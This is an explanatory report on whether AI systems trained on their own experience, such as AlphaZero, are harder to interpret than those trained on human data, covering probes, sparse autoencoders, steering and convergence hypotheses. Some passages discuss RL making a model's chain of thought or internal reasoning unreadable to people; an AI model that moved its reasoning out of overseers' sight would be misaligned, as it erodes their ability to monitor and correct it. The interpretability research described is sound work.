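# Interpretability of AI systems trained on their own experience and on human data

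## What is being compared, and what does it mean to interpret a trained system?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. This is hard because nobody writes the network's inner workings by hand. Programmers write a training procedure, which sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the network computes its output. A researcher can look at every weight in a chess network and still not know why it moved its bishop.

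Training procedures fall into two broad families. Imitation learning fits a system to recorded examples, mostly human ones, such as the next move in a person's game or the next word in a person's text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries actions and receives scores for them, and training makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The data is self-generated experience, meaning the system's own actions and the results it observes. Training a system by having it play a game against copies of itself is called self-play.

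Networks trained on human data might learn different concepts from those trained on their own experience. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) raised the possibility that earlier researchers had found human-like ideas in neural networks only because those networks had learned from human data. If so, a system that learns from its own experience could be much harder to understand.

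### One chess position, two corrections

In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, White moves a bishop to b5, where it attacks the knight that guards Black's central pawn. Black traditionally replies by moving a pawn to a6 to attack the bishop. In the Berlin defence, another good reply, Black leaves the bishop where it is and moves the other knight to f6.

An imitation network takes in the board and gives a probability for each possible move. Suppose it gives the pawn move 30% and the knight move 25%, and the person in the recorded game played the pawn move. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the move played, −log 0.30, or about 1.2. Training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error, so the pawn move gets a little more probability next time. If the next recorded player chose the knight move, training would raise that move's probability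 instead. Over millions of games, the probabilities approach the rates at which people choose each move, including blunders. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) describes Maia, a chess network trained this way on games from the website Lichess. Maia predicts the move a human will play, whereas an ordinary chess engine looks for the move that wins.

AlphaZero, built by the company DeepMind, learns chess by self-play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out its training rule. Start from the same 30% and 25%. Before choosing a move, the program runs a search: it plays out several hundred short continuations in its own memory, guided by the network's probabilities and evaluations, and counts how often each first move came up. Suppose 60% of the visits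 go to the knight move and 20% to the pawn move. Those shares become the target for the network's probabilities. The program then plays on to the end of the game, and the result becomes the target for a second output, the network's forecast of who will win. The whole error is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²

where *z* is the result (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), *v* the forecast, π(*a*) the search's share for move *a*, and *p*(*a*) the network's own probability for it. The last term only keeps the weights θ small. If the forecast was 0.1 and Black went on to win, the first term is 0.9² = 0.81, and training pushes the forecast up. The second term pulls the network towards the knight move. No person's choice enters at any point.

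The two corrections are more similar than they look. If π assigns all its probability to the move a person played, the second term reduces to −log *p* of that move, which is exactly the imitation error. The corrections differ in where the target comes from and in which positions the network is trained on, which come from people's games in one case and its own games in the other.

Self-play also doesn't always lead to the same preferences. McGrath and colleagues compared four training runs of AlphaZero that began from different random weights. In this position, two of the finished networks gave the knight move 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave the pawn move 89.2% and 85.8%. Human experts had long considered the knight move, the Berlin defence, slightly worse for Black before it became fashionable at the top level. A system trained without human examples may therefore settle on people's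 traditional choice or on one they were slow to appreciate, and the random starting weights can decide which. So a difference between a single self-play network and a single imitation network may be partly due to those starting weights.

### Most systems lie somewhere in between

Some systems learn from data that comes neither from people nor from a system pursuing a goal. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small network of the kind used for language, which was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, not to win. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from a much smaller collection of championship games between people.

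Most language models go through several kinds of training, which further complicates the comparison. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly human-written. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on example answers written by people or by another model. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the objectives of SFT and RL. For a question *x* and an example answer *y*, SFT minimises −log π(*y*|*x*), the same imitation error as before, where π(*y*|*x*) is now the probability the model gives to *y*. In RL, the model writes its own answers, and training maximises their average reward *r*(*x*, *y*). On an arithmetic problem, SFT makes the worked solution in the training data more likely. In RL, the model generates several attempts, a checker marks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

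| System | Source of the training targets | Human examples |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero; Leela Chess Zero, its open-source re-creation | Its own search and the results of its own games | None |
| Othello-GPT, random-game version | Randomly generated legal games | None |
| Maia | Moves that people played online | All |
| Base language models | Text from many sources | Most of the data |
| Language models with RL afterwards | Text first, then rewards for the model's own answers | Most of the early data |

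Even "none" needs a qualification, because people wrote the rules of chess into AlphaZero and designed its network. Some systems also don't fit neatly into one row. DeepMind's earlier Go program AlphaGo started from human games and improved by self-play, whereas its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human data, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. For *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a network for Leela on stored games from an earlier self-play run, because generating fresh games takes the most computation. That network learned by imitation, but not from human examples. The team used the same basic design for Maia-3, which learns from human games. This makes the two networks useful to compare, because in most comparisons the network's design changes along with the data.

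The last row matters most for language models, and by construction it mixes training on human data with training on the system's own experience. Jiang and colleagues note that the usual RL objective penalizes moving too far from the starting model. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to RL without SFT, started from a network trained on human text. Studies of such models can therefore show what RL changes, but not what a language model would be like without any training on human text.

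### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers use the word for at least four different achievements:

1. Known human concepts can be read from the activations. An activation is one of the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and the whole pattern of them is its representation of that input. A concept is a property that people can define or recognise, such as "the king is in check".
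2. Features found without labels make sense to people. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that responds to one kind of input. Here an algorithm finds the features first, and people try to say afterwards what they respond to.
3. People can trace the computation from input to output, and can test the account by intervening on it.
4. People can read the system's written reasoning. This applies to language models that write a chain of thought, the reasoning text before an answer. AlphaZero writes nothing of the kind.

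A system can be interpretable in one of these four ways but not the others. A chess network might contain a clear signal for "the king is in check" even though nobody can explain how that signal affects its choice of move. A language model might write clear reasoning while its activations remain hard to interpret. A claim that one kind of training gives "more interpretable" systems therefore means little unless it specifies which of the four it concerns.

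### Reading known concepts: the linear probe

The standard tool for known concepts is the linear probe, a very simple statistical model fitted on top of a finished network. McGrath and colleagues fed chess positions to AlphaZero and recorded the activations *z* at one layer, 16,384 numbers per position. The probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*g*(*z*) = *w* · *z* + *b*

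They chose *w* and *b* so that *g*(*z*) came as close as possible to the value of a concept, such as the mobility score that the conventional chess engine Stockfish calculates for the same position. For yes-or-no concepts, another function mapped the output to a value between 0 and 1. They penalized the weights so that each probe would tend to use a small share of the activations. The researchers fitted the probes for numerical concepts on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others.

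For numerical concepts the score is

*r*² = 1 − (squared error / variance)

Suppose a mobility score has a variance of 4 across the test positions. Guessing the average every time would give a mean squared error of 4 and an *r*² of 0. A probe with a mean squared error of 1 has an *r*² of 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and a perfect probe has an *r*² of 1. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that random guessing also scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. On this scale, 90% accuracy becomes 0.8.

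The probe is deliberately simple. The positions of the pieces fully determine whether a king is in check, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the answer from any representation that preserves the board. A simple probe can succeed only if the network has already done most of that computation.

### Finding features without labels

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each pattern of activations as a sum of a few of them. A transcoder does something similar for one layer's computation. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied one to Leela, and the arithmetic takes two lines:

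*z* = Top-*K*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*ŷ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Here *x* is the layer's input, and *z* now stands for the strengths of the features. Top-*K* keeps the *K* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second line computes the output *ŷ* from the remaining features. An SAE is trained so that *ŷ* matches *x*, while a transcoder is trained so that *ŷ* matches the layer's output for *x*. This makes the transcoder a sparse substitute for the layer, whose parts people can examine one at a time.

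People must then judge whether the features make sense. Lin and colleagues asked three chess players to rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent a pattern they saw in the squares where each feature or neuron was active. The transcoder's features averaged 4.15 and the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05. Three raters is a small sample, and a high rating means that the examples look alike to a chess player, not necessarily that the feature affects the move. Learned features may also be unnecessary for finding a concept that researchers can name beforehand. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) reports that SAE features do not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks.

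Two networks are hard to compare feature by feature, because feature 2,026 in one has no connection with feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder is an SAE that learns from two or more models at once. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an SFT version and an RL version of a base model on the same data, then used crosscoders to compare them with the base. The models in a crosscoder share one list of feature strengths, but each has its own set of directions for rebuilding its activations. The relative size of a feature's direction in each model shows how much each model uses the feature. If the size is 3 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model, the tuned model's share is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally, and a share near 1 means it is nearly exclusive to the tuned model.

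### Testing causes: patching and steering

The third meaning of "interpretable" requires experiments on the running network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as two chess positions that differ by one pawn, and copies some activations from the first run into the second. If the chosen move changes to match the first position, the copied activations carried the information that caused the difference. If the move stays the same, either other activations carry that information or the network has a second way to reach the same answer.

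Steering adds or removes one feature and leaves the rest of the pattern alone. In the method of Lin and colleagues, the new activations are

*h̃* = *h* + α(*a* · *d*)

where *d* is the feature's direction, *a* its current strength, and α the researcher's choice. Setting α to −1 subtracts the feature completely. The change in a move's probability then measures how much that move depended on the feature.

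A direction found by a probe can be used in the same way. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) added a probe's direction to Othello-GPT's activations to flip the colour of one disc in the network's internal representation of the board. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 2.72 errors on average without the intervention and 0.10 with it, which shows that they depend on that internal board.

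### What a probe score leaves open

Much of the evidence on self-play networks consists of probe scores, which are easy to over-interpret. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives a hypothetical score of 87.8 and points out that we can't call it high or low without something to compare it with.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own. They trained probes to read parts of speech from a language model, then trained the same kinds of probe to predict a random label assigned to each word. A flexible probe scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The model could not have encoded the random labels, so the flexible probe was mostly memorising words, and its high score on the real task was weak evidence of what the model encodes.

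Other controls fit the probe to different data. McGrath and colleagues also fitted probes directly to AlphaZero's input. Each player's piece count was easy to read there, so reading it perfectly from a deeper layer is not evidence of learned chess knowledge. Li and colleagues probed a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. A non-linear probe misclassified about 25% of the squares, compared with 1.7% at the best layer of the network trained on random games.

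Controls can reverse a comparison. When Hewitt and Liang compared two layers of one language model, the first had higher raw accuracy (97.2% to 96.6%), but the second had a larger gap in accuracy between real and nonsense tasks (31.4 points to 26.0). Since the ranking of two layers in the same model can depend on the measure used, a small difference in probe accuracy between a self-play network and an imitation network is not convincing evidence by itself.

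Low probe scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues found that linear probes for the Othello board were wrong on at least 20% of squares, and concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of it. Nanda and colleagues changed only the labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" levelled off at about 75% accuracy, but probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%, because the network represented whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. *Excess Separability* (2026) states the general rule that a negative result is weak evidence of absence. This matters most for systems that learned without human data, since such a network may well represent a concept close to a human one that the human definition misses.

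The most serious limit is that a probe can show that information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report an example in *Playing Dumb*. They studied Maia-2, a later version of Maia that takes the player's rating as an input, so the same weights can imitate a beginner or an expert. They collected more than a million positions where the network blunders at the lowest rating setting but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts were right about 96% of the time at every setting, yet the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time in the lowest band of ratings.

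Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which converts the internal state into a move, and the figure rose to 82.8%. This shows that the low-rated setting retained enough information to play well. It doesn't show where the original network goes wrong, because the new layers were trained to output the best moves. The network represented more than its moves showed, so its probe scores alone would overstate how well it played.

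*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a way to test whether a network uses a concept, which is to delete the concept's direction from the activations and measure how much performance drops. Chess concepts are hard to change separately on the board. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned in front of its own king, where moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Editing the activations avoids having to change the board, but it could put the network into a state that no real position would produce, where its output may no longer mean anything.

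## Why might learning from experience make a system harder to interpret, or easier?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, often called the father of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to learn mostly from their own experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking "may also make future AI systems harder to interpret". They include this in a short list of risks but don't develop it, and none of the 45 works they cite is an interpretability study. The claim is therefore a conjecture, and it has to be judged by the reasoning that people can supply for it.

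Silver and Sutton's essay comes closest to explaining why learning from experience might make a system harder to interpret when it discusses the medium in which a system thinks. A language model can write intermediate results into its own text and read them back, which in principle lets it carry out any algorithm. Silver and Sutton think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for this. They write that "more efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist" and suggest symbolic or continuous computations as examples.

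A system that reasoned by passing along its internal state instead of words could carry far more information per step, but nobody could read its reasoning as text. Suppose a model picks each word or word fragment from a list of 100,000. Each pick carries at most log₂ 100,000 bits of information, or about 17. If the model's internal state at that moment consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, the state could hold up to 65,536 bits. These are upper limits, and a network may use only a small part of that capacity.

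Silver and Sutton's own example is less worrying. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more through RL. Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But a formal proof is a list of steps that a computer can check and a mathematician can read one at a time, so people can still follow a proof even when the method is unfamiliar.

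Silver and Sutton have since put the programme into practice. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders,' hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, write that it uses no human data and that such agents can develop "non-human strategies for reasoning" (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*), though this is an investor's pitch rather than a research finding. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

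Sutton hopes for a simple core design. In an MIT lecture covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he imagined one that fits into about five pages of code. It would contain nothing specific to the world, and the agent would form its own abstractions while running. As with AlphaZero, people could then understand the learning procedure completely and still not understand what the agent had learned.

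### Why human data might make a network readable

A fork in chess is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Players look for forks, so a network that computes whether one is available will predict their moves better. Training a network to imitate recorded human games therefore tends to build that computation. In this way, human data could put human concepts into a network without anyone labelling them.

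A chess network trained by self-play doesn't learn to predict human players, but it still benefits from detecting forks, because forks win pieces. Human data makes a difference only for concepts that help to predict people without helping to win, such as which openings are in fashion. Lacking those concepts doesn't make a self-play network harder to interpret. Learning concepts that help to win but that people have never formed would.

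Silver and Sutton give a historical argument that there are useful concepts that humans lack. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that ran its own tests could likewise move beyond its makers' ideas, and they would then be in the position of a Newtonian physicist reading about quantum mechanics. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, because physicists did learn quantum mechanics, which shows that people can come to understand some concepts that are unfamiliar at first.

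The choice of reward also matters for interpretability. Silver and Sutton argue that when people rate a model's answers, the model can't discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They prefer measurements from the environment, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material. Raters may mark down an answer they can't follow, whereas exam results can improve even if nobody knows why the teaching worked. Silver and Sutton propose that people could still change the reward when they noticed bad effects, but people could do this by observing the system's behaviour, without looking inside it.

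The argument that learning from experience makes a system harder to interpret has a large gap. Training a network to predict human choices doesn't reward readability either, since two networks can make the same predictions by different computations. Human data pushes a network towards human-like moves, but it may not make the network's internal workings human-like.

The case that learning from experience makes a system harder to interpret is much stronger for a chain of thought than for the activations of a chess network, because a chain of thought is part of the model's output. Imitation learning scores every word of a worked solution against the example. If reinforcement learning scores only the final answer, the reward doesn't require the words before it to make sense to a reader, although the usual penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much they change.

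Unfamiliar training data also makes a system harder to interpret. Interpretability researcher Chris Olah has argued that understanding a model requires understanding the data it works on. Chess players know human games well, but a self-play network learns from millions of games that nobody has watched. Players might find a feature baffling simply because it responds to a pattern that is common in those games and rare in human ones.

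### Why strength might matter more than the source of the data

Olah has also conjectured that the trend in interpretability reverses several times as models become more capable. Evan Hubinger reported this in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long discussions with Olah, but stressed that the account was Hubinger's own interpretation. On this account, very simple models are easy to interpret. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient shows how much one input counts. Somewhat larger models are harder to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. More capable models then become easier again as their concepts become clearer. In Olah's example, the image classifier InceptionV1 was more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and less capable one.

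Olah expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which they would move on to "still crisp but now quite alien concepts". A crisp but alien feature would respond to a definite kind of input, so an SAE might isolate it cleanly, but people would still struggle to say what the inputs had in common.

Hubinger thought the final fall in interpretability might only reflect the limits of human readers. If people had AI help in examining the network, interpretability might level off or keep rising instead. On that view, a network's interpretability depends on who is examining it and with what tools, so better tools could make the same network more interpretable.

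There is little evidence for the conjecture. Both image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled, and neither was close to the level of capability at which Olah expected interpretability to fall. The conjecture is also about capability, not the source of the data. This matters for chess because AlphaZero plays far better than any person, while Maia imitates ordinary players. If AlphaZero's features were harder to explain, its strength alone would account for that under Olah's conjecture. A self-play network that stopped training at amateur level should then be no harder to explain than Maia.

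Olah also suggested that, instead of building agents, researchers could train a model only to predict data and then use interpretability tools to extract what it had learned, much as scientists use a microscope. Hubinger contrasts this with training an RL agent. The reason for preferring a predictor was that agents which act in the world are dangerous, and nobody had shown that predictors are easier to interpret.

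### Why the task might impose the same concepts

The main argument that learning from experience makes no difference to interpretability is that good concepts come from the world, so any good learner will find them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and set out a plan to test it in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A box of gas contains a huge number of molecules, but someone across the room can predict its effects from a few numbers such as temperature and pressure, because the remaining detail stops mattering at a distance. Wentworth conjectures that most systems have short summaries of this kind, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that very different minds would form roughly the same ones.

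The idea carries over to chess if we measure distance in future moves. An extra rook usually still matters thirty moves later, while the exact square of one pawn may not. Representing the balance of pieces should therefore be very useful to a network that forecasts the result, whether it learned from human games or its own. McGrath and colleagues did find many human chess concepts in AlphaZero.

The hypothesis is much less helpful for sharp tactics, where moving one pawn by one square can reverse the result and no short summary of the position is enough. People also may not have found all the useful summaries of chess, and a stronger player could have more of them. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's work, Chan, Lang and Jenner objected more generally that the existing theorems didn't yet support the hypothesis's central claims and that too few experiments had been done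 to support it.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that as neural networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. They reason that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so each added task rules some out.

To measure agreement, they took each input's nearest neighbours in one network's activations and counted how many were also its neighbours in another's. If two of an image's ten neighbours match, that image scores 0.2, and the average over many inputs is the score for the pair of networks. They compared vision models with language models using pictures and their captions, and found that better language models agreed more with the vision models. Yet the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise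 or weak agreement.

Their mathematical argument contains an assumption that matters a great deal here. They consider an idealised network that learns which observations occur together. For two observations *a* and *b*, the similarity it ends up with is, apart from a constant,

log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))]

Suppose two patterns each occur in 10% of positions from human games, and both occur together in 4%. That is 4 times the 1% expected by chance, and the logarithm of this ratio is about 1.4, so a network trained on these games treats the patterns as related. If each pattern is equally common in self-play but they occur together in only 1% of positions, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A network trained on self-play would then treat them as unrelated, even though both networks had learned their data perfectly. The argument for convergence applies only when the underlying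 events occur together at the same rates, which human games and self-play don't guarantee. Chess networks also learn by a different rule from the idealised one, so the example shows only a way convergence could fail.

Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that perform well on many tasks, and accept that specialised ones may not converge. AlphaZero's chess network is highly specialised, since it only plays chess. Even where networks do converge with each other, two superhuman networks could have closely matching representations of concepts that no person has.

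Later tests gave mixed results. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one model's representations of text into another's without any matching pairs to learn from, which would hardly be possible if the two had unrelated geometry. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity measures rise with network size even when there is no real similarity. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though different networks still placed the same inputs near each other. Neither study compared human data with self-generated experience. The models had learned from material that people wrote, photographed or selected, which could itself explain some of the similarity.

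### Why a single goal might be simpler than many people

There is also a case that experience makes a network easier to interpret. An imitation network has to predict people of every level, including their mistakes. If *k* stands for a type of player, the best prediction for move *a* is

*p*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*k*) *p*ₖ(*a*)

Suppose a chess position offers a pawn that is a trap. Beginners take it 70% of the time and experts 10%. If the player is equally likely to be either, a network trained to imitate humans should give taking the pawn a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%. If a stated rating or the earlier moves make it 90% likely that the player is a beginner, the probability should rise to 64%. The imitation network predicts better if it represents why the pawn is attractive, why taking it is bad, and who is playing. A self-play network only needs to represent that taking it is bad.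 Base language models do the same task as the imitation network on a much larger scale, since they must predict text by experts, children and liars.

The self-play network doesn't necessarily have simpler workings. The imitation network's additional concepts may be among its most readable ones, because people are good at naming human habits. Training toward the same goal can also produce different methods. AlphaZero's four training runs had the same goal but did not all favor the same reply in the Ruy Lopez.

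The advantage may also disappear outside board games. Silver and Sutton propose agents whose rewards would change with each user's wishes and whose experience would include dealing with people. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, though much of that experience is of humans. An agent that learns this way would have to model people too. In the design Sutton described at MIT, the agent also invents its own sub-problems in pursuit of reward, so somebody inspecting it would have to work out many goals that no person had written down.

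### What would count against each argument

An experiment could test these arguments by comparing networks that differ only in whether they learn from their own experience or from human data. The networks should have the same design and size, and each kind of training should start from several sets of random weights. The data should match in amount and variety, since variety may affect interpretability whether the data comes from people or from the system itself. The table uses the four meanings of "interpretable" from the previous section.

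| Argument | Meaning of "interpretable" | Prediction | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data supplies human concepts | Known concepts can be read from activations | At equal playing strength, probes read human concepts better from the imitation network, after controls | The self-play network scores as well or better |
| Reward favours whatever works, understood or not | People can trace and test the computation | Deleting the directions for human concepts barely weakens a self-play network | Its play gets much worse, while deleting random directions does little |
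| Concepts become alien above human level (Olah) | Features found without labels make sense | Past human level, players' descriptions of features become worse at predicting when those features are active | The descriptions work as well for the strongest networks |
| The task imposes the same concepts | Known concepts can be read; features make sense | A self-play and an imitation network of equal strength share nearly as many features as two self-play networks do | They share far fewer |
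| A single goal is simpler than many people | People can trace and test the computation | Researchers need fewer features to reproduce a self-play network's choices to a given accuracy | They need as many or more |
| Human language is an inefficient medium for thought | People can read the written reasoning | With rewards for final answers only, readers find the reasoning harder to follow as RL continues | It stays equally readable while the answers improve |

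To separate the effect of human data on interpretability from that of playing strength, researchers could save copies of a self-play network throughout its training and compare each one with an imitation network of the same strength. If human data makes a network easier to interpret, the imitation network should have that advantage even at amateur strength. If Olah is right, the two should be about equally interpretable at that level, and the self-play network should become harder to interpret only after it surpasses the best human players. Imitation networks trained on ordinary human games are unlikely to get much stronger than those players, so the comparison will be hardest to make at the strengths where interpretability is the greatest concern.

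## Do networks that never saw a human game contain human concepts?

Before anyone probed AlphaZero, researchers had found human-like concepts in other networks. Some neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to recognisable objects. But McGrath and colleagues point out that those networks had all learned from human data, which could have supplied the concepts.

AlphaZero's chess network offers a way to check, because it never saw a human game and its training objective doesn't reward human-like play or activations. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls it an ideal independent test for this reason, which is a little strong because McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero didn't include a network trained to imitate human play. They compared AlphaZero with its own input and its own untrained state, so they could find out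 whether human concepts appear without human data, but not whether human data would have made them clearer.

### AlphaZero's network and its training

The network receives the current position, several earlier positions from the same game, and facts such as whether each side may still castle. This input passes through 20 blocks. After each block the network holds 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes 16,384 activations. If *z*ₖ stands for the activations after block *k*, the next block computes

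*z*ₖ₊₁ = *z*ₖ + *f*ₖ(*z*ₖ)

Each block adds a correction to what it receives. If an early block detects that the king is in check, that information remains available to later blocks unless one of them cancels it. Inside a block, two operations called convolutions combine each square's numbers with those of nearby squares, so information about a distant bishop takes several blocks to reach the king's square. After the last block, one small set of layers produces the move probabilities and another predicts the game's result.

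During self-play, the program keeps the latest million positions in a buffer, with at most 30 from any one game. Each training step adjusts the network's weights using 4,096 of these positions, and after every 1,000 steps the updated network is used for self-play. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps, saved copies along the way, and studied the copies with the search switched off. Their results describe what the network computes in a single pass, which is only part of how the full program chooses a move.

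### How the study looked for concepts

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. Their simplest example returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop (the "bishop pair") and 0 otherwise. Other concepts are harder to compute, such as a score comparing how freely each side's pieces can move.

Programmers had already written many such functions for conventional chess engines. The team used the components of Stockfish 8's evaluation, which include material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen.

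The positions came from 100,000 games drawn at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe for each concept at each layer and saved stage of training. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because otherwise a probe for a rare concept could score well by always predicting no. This left less data for the rarest concepts, but still at least 50,363 training positions.

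The study used three controls: probes on the raw input, probes on the untrained network, and probes for random labels, which scored zero everywhere. If probes for a concept score well on the trained network and the controls score poorly, training must have made the concept easier to read.

### What the network represents, and when

McGrath and colleagues drew a "what–when–where" plot for each concept, a surface whose height shows the probe's score at each training step and layer. In many of the plots, scores start low and often stay low at every layer until about 32,000 steps, or 3% of the training run. At later steps, they rise steeply through the first blocks and level off, typically by the tenth. By the end of training, probes could predict many of the human concepts with high but not perfect accuracy.

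The bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers, according to the description in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*. Several other concepts depart from the common shape in ways that matter for interpreting the scores:

| Concept | What it measures | Where and when probes can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Mate threat | Whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move | Accuracy keeps rising through the whole network |
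| Stockfish's total score | Its overall verdict on the position | Best at block 10, after a million steps |
| Stockfish's threats score | Attacks on pieces | Agreement rises, then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger |
| Stockfish's material score | The value of each side's pieces | Harder to read from later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's imbalance score | An adjustment for the mix of pieces on each side | Readable in early layers but not in the last one |

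The three probe scores that fell did so while the network was still improving, so a lower score can't simply mean a worse grasp of chess. The later layers may blend material into a broader judgement of who is winning, so that a probe can no longer separate it out. Or AlphaZero may have come to assess threats better than Stockfish's formula does, which would lower its score because the probe measures agreement with that formula.

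The findings don't depend on one set of starting weights. McGrath and colleagues produced the same plots for a second training run. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) repeated the probing on a Leela Chess Zero network, which had the same 20-block design as AlphaZero and was trained by self-play on volunteers' computers around the world. The paper tested for eight concepts at 12 stages of training and reports a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. The network first learned to represent strongly whether it was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. Concepts about pawns were stronger in the earlier layers. Other researchers can check this replication because Leela's weights are public, while AlphaZero's are not.

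### The worst errors had something in common

The probe for Stockfish's total score was good but imperfect. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where it was least accurate, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

Suppose Black has just taken White's queen with its own, and White can recapture on the next move. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board and puts White a queen behind. This does no harm in a real game, because Stockfish searches through exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and use the network's forecast there, so the network does better if its forecast allows for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had learned a small amount of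 look-ahead for this reason. The probe's output reflected that look-ahead and so differed from the formula's.

If this explanation is right, the probe's largest errors occur where the network's version of the concept is better than the one people wrote down. Most chess players would also say that White is not losing in such a position, so the network's version is closer to human judgement here than the programmer's shortcut.

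### Which concepts predict the network's forecast

To relate the concepts to the network's output, which probe scores alone can't do, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict its forecast *v* directly from human concepts:

*v̂* = tanh(*w* · *c* + *b*)

*c* is a list of concept values for the position, *w* gives each concept a weight, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. In the first version, *c* held only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Suppose the fit gave a pawn a weight of 0.1 and a knight 0.3, with *b* at zero. A knight would then be worth three pawns, and for a player with an extra knight but one pawn fewer, the predicted forecast would be tanh(0.3 − 0.1), or about 0.2.

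Beginners learn that a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. After 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights had moved close to these values. Nobody had given them to AlphaZero, and its training could have produced others.

The second version used Stockfish's broader concepts, rescaled so that their weights were comparable. At the start of training, no concept predicted the forecast. Material and space began to predict it by 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility did so only after 8,000 steps and became substantially more important from 32,000, about when the probes' scores for many concepts rose sharply. Imbalance gained a tiny weight at 32,000 steps and soon lost it, which fits with its absence from the last layer. These results are averages over three training runs.

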